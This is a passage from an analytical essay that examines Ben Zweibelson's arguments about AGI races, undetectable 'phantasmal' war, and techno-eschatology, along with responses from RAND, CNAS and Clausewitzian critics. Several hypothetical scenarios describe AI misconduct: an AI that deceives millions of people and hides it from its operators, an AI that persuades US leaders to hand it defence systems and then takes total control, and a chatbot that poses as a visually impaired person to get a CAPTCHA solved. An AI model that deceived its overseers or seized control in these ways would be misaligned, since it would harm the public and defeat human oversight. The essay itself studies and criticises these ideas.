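This sign is easiest to look for in mathematics, because a computer can check a suitably written proof line by line. An AI that solved long-open mathematical problems would be doing work at least equal to a good dissertation. That would count strongly against the boomers' claim that machines cannot match human creativity and make Zweibelson's shorter timeline look more reasonable.

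It would be weaker evidence about war, where a strategy's success depends on how an enemy responds, so nobody can check it the way a computer checks a proof. Zweibelson's sign also depends on the assumption that a system able to do doctoral work can use that work to improve itself, but proving a new theorem does not by itself make a model more capable.

### Winning a race and losing control

Zweibelson addresses his advice to what he calls the "Free World". He wants governments to keep the methods for building AGI secret, because he accepts Aschenbrenner's warning that technology companies are highly vulnerable to theft. He would build as much of the critical infrastructure as possible on American territory, and use sanctions and export controls on advanced chips to slow China and Russia. He also reports a proposal to use trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. If the United States reached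 AGI in early 2028 with China only three to six months behind, that lead might be too short. Following Aschenbrenner, he writes that a lead of one to two years could leave time to move on to superintelligence with less risk.

A lead of this kind is useful only if AGI comes before superintelligence, but Zweibelson opens the essay by defining them as the same thing. The race would then end when someone builds AGI. If superintelligence is a later stage, the first country to reach AGI has a machine that people might still understand and control, and its rival has not yet lost. Pavel and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the two separately.

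The best defence of Zweibelson is that a gap of less than a year is too short for planners to rely on, but the short gap is a forecast too. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of machines that could do most human jobs, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Those answers are more than a decade old, and rapid progress since then is a reason to expect a faster transition, but it doesn't make one certain.

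By Zweibelson's own argument, a long lead is also dangerous, because it gives the country that is behind more time to see that it is losing and to attack. Secrecy could add to the danger, since the rival would have to guess how close the leading country was to building a superintelligence.

The harder problem is that Zweibelson urges democracies to win a race whose winner may lose control of what it has built. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it makes no difference who wins. In Zweibelson's defence, if China is going to build AGI anyway, American restraint would leave the danger from the machine in place and add the danger of a hostile government controlling it. A country with enough of a lead could also slow down and work on safety. These arguments justify racing only if China cannot be dissuaded and the leader actually slows down once it is ahead.

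RAND's "New '90s" scenario is close to the future Zweibelson wants. In it, the United States is more than a year ahead, and export controls and strict security may help to keep it there. But Pavel and colleagues assume that US developers succeed in aligning AGI, or making it pursue the goals they intend. Zweibelson doubts that anyone can do this reliably.

The risk of losing control may also change what each country should do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the race as a case in which two sides may both compete although both would do better by cooperating. According to RAND's summary, each country might push ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, or both might conclude that the risks of haste outweigh the benefits of coming first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General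 Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. If the winner is likely to lose control, as Zweibelson fears, winning is worth less, which makes an agreement to hold back more attractive.

He suggests that international rules like those on nuclear weapons might work if countries adopted them before anyone built AGI, but he doubts that authoritarian states would comply. His view of whether anyone could check compliance has shifted. In 2023 he stressed that AI is digital and gives off no radiation for inspectors to detect. In 2026 he noted that AGI seems to require large computing centres, advanced chips and groups of specialists, and that these signs may be enough for international enforcement.

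Some analysts would stop trying to win the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI development takes. Mazarr thinks fear of a rival's superintelligence could lead to preventive war, so he proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

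CNAS questions whether winning the race to AGI would be as decisive as Zweibelson believes. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. AGI is also less central to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, although it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. CNAS still shares some of Zweibelson's instincts. It wants to keep American technology from helping China develop AI, and it advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. But it also wants regular talks with Beijing. In May 2026, three months after Zweibelson's essay appeared, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

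## Whether it would still be war: undetectable conflict, a last war and readers' responses

Zweibelson thinks AI could undermine the assumption that Washington and Beijing could each recognise an attack by the other, which any agreement between them would rely on. In *War Becoming Phantasmal* he describes conflicts that people could not detect or understand, and in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* he describes a conflict after which humans would never fight another war. Both ideas depend on his claim that AI could change what war is, as well as how fast and how destructively people wage it.

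### Strong emergence

A whole is strongly emergent if it has properties that nobody could reduce to those of its parts. Zweibelson takes the idea from Jochen Fromm, who sorts emergence into four types. Type III covers much of complex human behaviour, in which new forms appear unpredictably and displace old ones. Type IV, or strong emergence, is so transformative that nobody could predict it even in principle. Examples include the origin of life and the rise of beings with a culture.

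Zweibelson imagines a snake eating a kitten to show how levels of reality can be independent. People find kittens cute and snakes frightening. The kitten is food to the snake's gut, and the atoms in both animals exist whether or not one eats the other. He argues that war belongs to the level that appeared with human culture. If a general AI opened a further level, its conflicts might involve concepts as foreign to us as cuteness is to a digestive tract. He also compares people in such a conflict to a bomb-sniffing dog, which does useful work in a war without any concept of the campaign.

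Zweibelson's analogy of a dog that doesn't notice a war supports the idea of undetectable war better than the theory of emergence does. Emergence may explain why something new appears, but not why people would fail to notice it. Life is a standard example of strong emergence, and it is easy to observe. The dog misses the war because its mind is too limited, so Zweibelson needs the premise that AI will surpass people as far as people surpass dogs. He also counts the printing press among the most radical cases of emergence, though its effects were surprising but not obviously irreducible. If nobody can predict strong emergence even in principle, his forecast that it will transform war this century needs some other support.

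### Wars that nobody notices

Zweibelson calls a war phantasmal if the people caught up in it cannot detect it, or cannot conceive of it as war. He argues that in every past war the participants knew they were in one, even when they disagreed about what war was. Most Danes under Nazi occupation resisted without violence and rejected the idea that armies decide the outcome, but they knew that Germany had invaded. He expects phantasmal war to join conventional and irregular war as a third kind, and perhaps to become the main one.

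In his most concrete example, armed, AI-controlled spacecraft from rival countries pass behind the Moon and lose radio contact with Earth. A trail of debris appears around the time they should have come back into view. No human ordered or saw an attack, and Zweibelson asks whether the event would be war. If one craft survived and reported what had happened, the other country might reject its account, and an ordinary war could follow.

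However, the debris and the software that each country installed are evidence. Zweibelson suggests that programmers might unknowingly start such a war before launch through the rules they write. Investigators could argue about those rules much as they argue about the causes of a plane crash. Zweibelson also mentions Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Its origins remain obscure, he writes, but the attack quickly became public.

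In another example, which is harder to investigate, an AI might carry out millions of small deceptions in seconds, enough to swing an election or slow an economy, and then decide not to tell its own operators. Zweibelson expects the first conflicts of this sort to arise where space operations, cyberspace and special operations overlap. That would give a central role to two US commands he has worked for, Space Command and Special Operations Command. His experience there may have helped him see the possibility, but may also have led him to overrate it.

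He combines two ideas here that call for different evidence. One is mass deception, in which somebody attacks a population and conceals the attack or who carried it out. Investigators could in principle uncover that. The other is conflict beyond human comprehension, in which superior minds fight in ways that people would not recognise as fighting even if they were watching. No evidence could confirm such a conflict, because if people could identify it, they could partly comprehend it. The word "phantasmal" suits only the deception, because a phantasm is something a person perceives when nothing is there, and an incomprehensible war would exist without anyone perceiving it.

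An incomprehensible war might still cause a power failure or a market crash, which would give investigators somewhere to start. If it had no effect on people, it wouldn't change what a government should do. Zweibelson's best reply is that each effect might have an ordinary explanation, so nobody would think to investigate. That possibility is a good reason for better monitoring, but it doesn't show that any particular crash was part of a war.

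### An attack on shared reality

By 2026 deception had become the main idea in Zweibelson's account of phantasmal war, which he now describes as an attack on "societal epistemology", a society's collective ability to tell fact from fiction. A general AI could launch untraceable cyberattacks, crash financial markets and flood social media with convincing fakes. An army would lose without a battle because its soldiers no longer shared the beliefs that motivated them. He calls this collapse of meaning more devastating than a nuclear attack, though he concedes in a note that many readers might protest.

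The idea draws partly on the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who declared in 1991 that the Gulf War did not take place. Zweibelson takes him to mean that most people experienced an artificial version of the war in place of the real events. Baudrillard thought people created this illusion themselves, and Zweibelson adds that a machine could create it for them.

He illustrates the attack with a fictional invasion of Taiwan. In June 2030 China announces that it has built a general AI and intends to seize the island to demonstrate its power. Chinese ships launch swarms of drones, and Taiwan's infrastructure begins to fail. Almost overnight, 80 per cent of Taiwanese citizens stop wanting to resist. The only correlation outsiders can find is that the other 20 per cent seem to avoid certain social media or to have little access to computers because of age, disability or poverty.

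Investigators of a mass deception would hope to find a correlation like this. They could recover what the platforms had shown each person, compare similar people who had used the platforms more or less, and find out when each person's opinion changed. They would also have to rule out simpler explanations. People who saw an invasion fleet and a failing power supply might decide to surrender without any manipulation, and people who were offline might know less about either. Old or poor people might also have held different views from the start. Zweibelson never explains how the AI changes anyone's mind, so he assumes the persuasive power that the story is supposed to illustrate.

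His real cases are much smaller. Someone used fake audio of the US president to discourage people from voting in a primary election. In a test, a chatbot pretended to be a person with impaired vision to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Scammers reportedly used AI to imitate a Philadelphia woman's granddaughter. These cases show that AI can help deceive individuals, but people discovered all three deceptions, and none comes close to reversing a whole country's opinion.

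The 2026 essay's opening scenario is closer to incomprehensible conflict. An American AI urges US leaders to give it access to all defence systems, arguing that nothing else can stop a Chinese attack. On 27 May 2030 it takes total control of them. Within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart rates the threat at nearly 100 per cent and responds, and the two systems destroy each other invisibly. Within hours almost all advanced technology stops working, returning humanity to seventeenth-century conditions, and neither country is sure who won.

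People in this story don't notice the fighting, but they could hardly fail to notice that a war had happened, because the technology around them has collapsed. The Chinese system's motive is also familiar, as it strikes because it expects an attack. People can't discover how the machines fought or which side won. Zweibelson writes that the systems cannot "directly" harm humans, yet they destroy the technology that feeds and treats billions of people. The scenario works better as a warning about badly written safety rules than as an example of unknowable war.

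### Can people be at war without knowing it?

Zweibelson holds that war exists only as long as people share the idea of it, and he uses Searle's example of a murderous cocktail party to show that deaths alone do not make a war. On that premise, a conflict that nobody thinks of as a war would seem not to be one.

He could answer that people already have the concept of war, and that an event can fit a shared concept before anyone notices. A recession exists only because people trade with, lend to and employ one another, yet it can start months before economists identify it. A secret Chinese attack on Taiwanese opinion could be an act of war in the same way. This answer works for deception, but the hidden attack then counts as war only because it fits what people already mean by the word, which gives no reason to think that war itself has changed.

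The machines might instead have the concept of war. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson wrote that war is whatever humans believe it to be, and that this might not hold for nonhuman entities. In 2024 he imagined people agreeing that no war was happening while those waging war on them knew that one was.

It is unclear why the machines' activity should count as "war". We could presumably understand their concept if it resembled ours, and if it didn't, another word might be a better translation. Zweibelson suggests that a superior AI might regard people as we regard ants, but few of us would say we are at war with ants.

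### The Clausewitzian reply

Clausewitz defined war as an act of violence intended to compel an opponent to fulfil our will, and he tied it to political purpose. Defenders of the traditional doctrine would argue that violence without such a purpose is something else, such as a massacre or an accident, and that AI alters only war's character.

Shaheer Ahmad (2026) defends the doctrine in *How the Nature of Warfare Affects the AI Optimism*, published by The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website. Ahmad describes war as a duel between opponents with competing political wills. He argues that AI systems draw inferences from existing data, whereas a commander has to make sense of events nobody anticipated. His example is the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, in which both countries departed from their established rules of engagement and fired surface-to-surface missiles at each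 other for the first time.

Ahmad is not replying to Zweibelson, but both treat war as a social institution that is nonlinear and cannot be reduced to rules. Zweibelson takes this as evidence against a fixed nature of war and Ahmad takes it as evidence for one, which suggests that we cannot determine whether war has a fixed nature from its complexity alone. Ahmad's case against AI concerns contemporary systems and does not show that a general AI would lack judgement. Unpredictable enemies are also a problem for human commanders.

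An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, likewise holds that war is always political, violent and fought in and among societies. It argues that technology often changes less than people expect, citing the historian Trevor Dupuy's calculation that Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812 and Hitler's armoured forces at about 10 in 1941. But it also accepts that a country may not know when a cyberwar began or who started it, and that AI will bring an "incomprehensible" logic into military decisions. A Clausewitzian can therefore accept much of Zweibelson's forecast and still deny that war's nature will change.

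A column in The Japan Times argues that no algorithm can decide what a nation's war aims should be. Many people would agree that no algorithm should do so, but as a prediction, the claim assumes what Zweibelson disputes.

Zweibelson replies to the Clausewitzians that their reasoning is more relevant when humans fight humans with tools that "obey the human hand". He asks why a vastly superior mind would limit itself to the ideas of a nineteenth-century Prussian. But Clausewitz's definition is a description of war, so combatants don't have to follow it for it to apply. A machine that used violence to make a rival submit would be waging war by that definition, even if it had never encountered *On War*.

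Whether such a conflict would be war then depends largely on who can count as an opponent. Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* objects to critics who read the definition as covering only wars between states. If opponents need not be states, perhaps they need not be human either. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war to conflict between humans and general AI. He argues that failures of information are especially likely, partly because people struggle to measure an AI's capabilities and cannot interpret how it works. Zweibelson thinks AI's strangeness takes conflict beyond existing theories of war, whereas Goldstein uses one of those theories to analyse it.

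The doctrine can hold whether or not a fight between machines counts as war. If war requires human political purposes, such a fight is not war, and the nature of war is unaffected. If machines can have purposes of their own, it is the old kind of war with new participants. But organised destruction outside human control would be just as dangerous whatever it was called, and an army that prepared only for familiar wars might not be ready for it. The Clausewitzian reply does not answer that part of Zweibelson's warning.

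### A war to end all wars

Techno-eschatology starts from the three philosophies of war that Rapoport set out in his 1968 introduction to *On War*. In the political philosophy, which is Clausewitz's, states use war repeatedly as an instrument, as in a game of strategy. In the eschatological philosophy, history is heading for a final battle that will end all war. Zweibelson's examples are Judgement Day and the Marxist world revolution. In the cataclysmic philosophy, war is a disaster that befalls people, like a fire or an epidemic, and the task is to prevent it.

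Rapoport was a peace researcher as well as a mathematician. Wiherheimo's *Kataklysminen ja strateginen käsitys sodasta* ("The cataclysmic and strategic conceptions of war") introduced Rapoport's ideas to Finnish readers after he chaired the founding conference of the International Peace Research Association in Groningen.

In techno-eschatology, general AI takes the place of God or the proletariat. Zweibelson foresees up to three stages of conflict, in which people race to build the AI, those who have it confront those who do not, and finally humans face the AI itself. He thinks conventional ideas about war could help in the race, and that the losers would cling to them afterwards. No existing philosophy of war would be relevant against an unconstrained AI. War would then end because the AI had destroyed humanity, transformed it or taken away its ability to fight. He suggests a similar fate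 might explain why we have found no other civilisations in the universe, though he admits the idea has little merit in a discussion of national security.

The people Zweibelson calls neo-Luddites expect disaster from strong AI and might use violence to stop it. He does not assign them to any of Rapoport's philosophies in the 2026 essay, but the cataclysmic one fits best, because they see advanced AI as a calamity to prevent. Some might demand an international ban or refuse to use the technology. The cataclysmic philosophy fits those who take up arms less well, since a last stand to save the species is itself an eschatological story. Zweibelson expects such a resistance to lose, probably without realising it.

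Phantasmal war would also be cataclysmic for ordinary people, because it would happen to them without their choosing or understanding it. This is hard to reconcile with techno-eschatology, on which Zweibelson wants governments to base their AI strategy. Religious and Marxist eschatologies usually give believers a part in a struggle they can recognise. Zweibelson concedes that people will not know when, where or how the last battle might occur, and that this frustrates any attempt to build a coherent strategy.

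Belief in a last war could also make one more likely. Zweibelson warns that authoritarian regimes would use AI to complete their "eschatological visions", then asks democracies to plan around a final conflict of their own. He credits nuclear-armed states' willingness to accept partial defeats with helping to prevent a nuclear war, but a government that believes it has only one chance has little reason to accept such a defeat. A government can coherently plan for a final war it believes is inevitable, as Marxists organised for a revolution they believed was inevitable, but doing so would be dangerous if the forecast were wrong.

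### How readers have responded

The four essays appear to have drawn little response. No scholarly citations by other authors or published replies are readily found, though some may exist. The Clausewitzian articles above are part of a general debate about AI and war, not replies to Zweibelson.

His 2025 book has received more attention. The publisher's description of *Reconceptualizing War* includes a promotional endorsement from the military writer David Kilcullen, who says the book should be "mandatory reading". Stephen Satkiewicz, an independent scholar, interviewed Zweibelson about it for the New Books Network podcast episode *Ben Zweibelson, "Reconceptualizing War" (Helion, 2025)*. The notes for another podcast interview, *Episode 19*, list *The Singleton Paradox* and *War Becoming Phantasmal* among his recent articles.

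The most detailed reader's account is *Book Shelf 25-15 ~ How does Grok grok Reconceptualizing War* (2025) by the wargaming blogger Rocky Mountain Navy, who calls the book a "tough slog". The blogger planned to finish it in a week but expects to need a third week. Zweibelson wants strategists to combine rival theories of war, and the blogger points out that wargamers would have to understand the combination before they could test it in a game.

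The same post reproduces a longer review that Zweibelson asked the chatbot Grok 4 to write from his manuscript. The review praises the book's breadth but questions whether anyone can combine theories that the book treats as incompatible. It calls the passages on general AI "more sci-fi than scholarly". Zweibelson disagreed with a criticism about ethics but found no errors, and he said the text read like a legitimate book review. He added that Grok invented some details when he tried the same test with another of his books, *Bad War Stories*.

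Grok, an AI, wrote the text at the author's request, so it is weak evidence of how readers received the book. The Rocky Mountain Navy blogger still decided to use it as a framework for reading the remaining chapters, because Zweibelson had found it reasonable.
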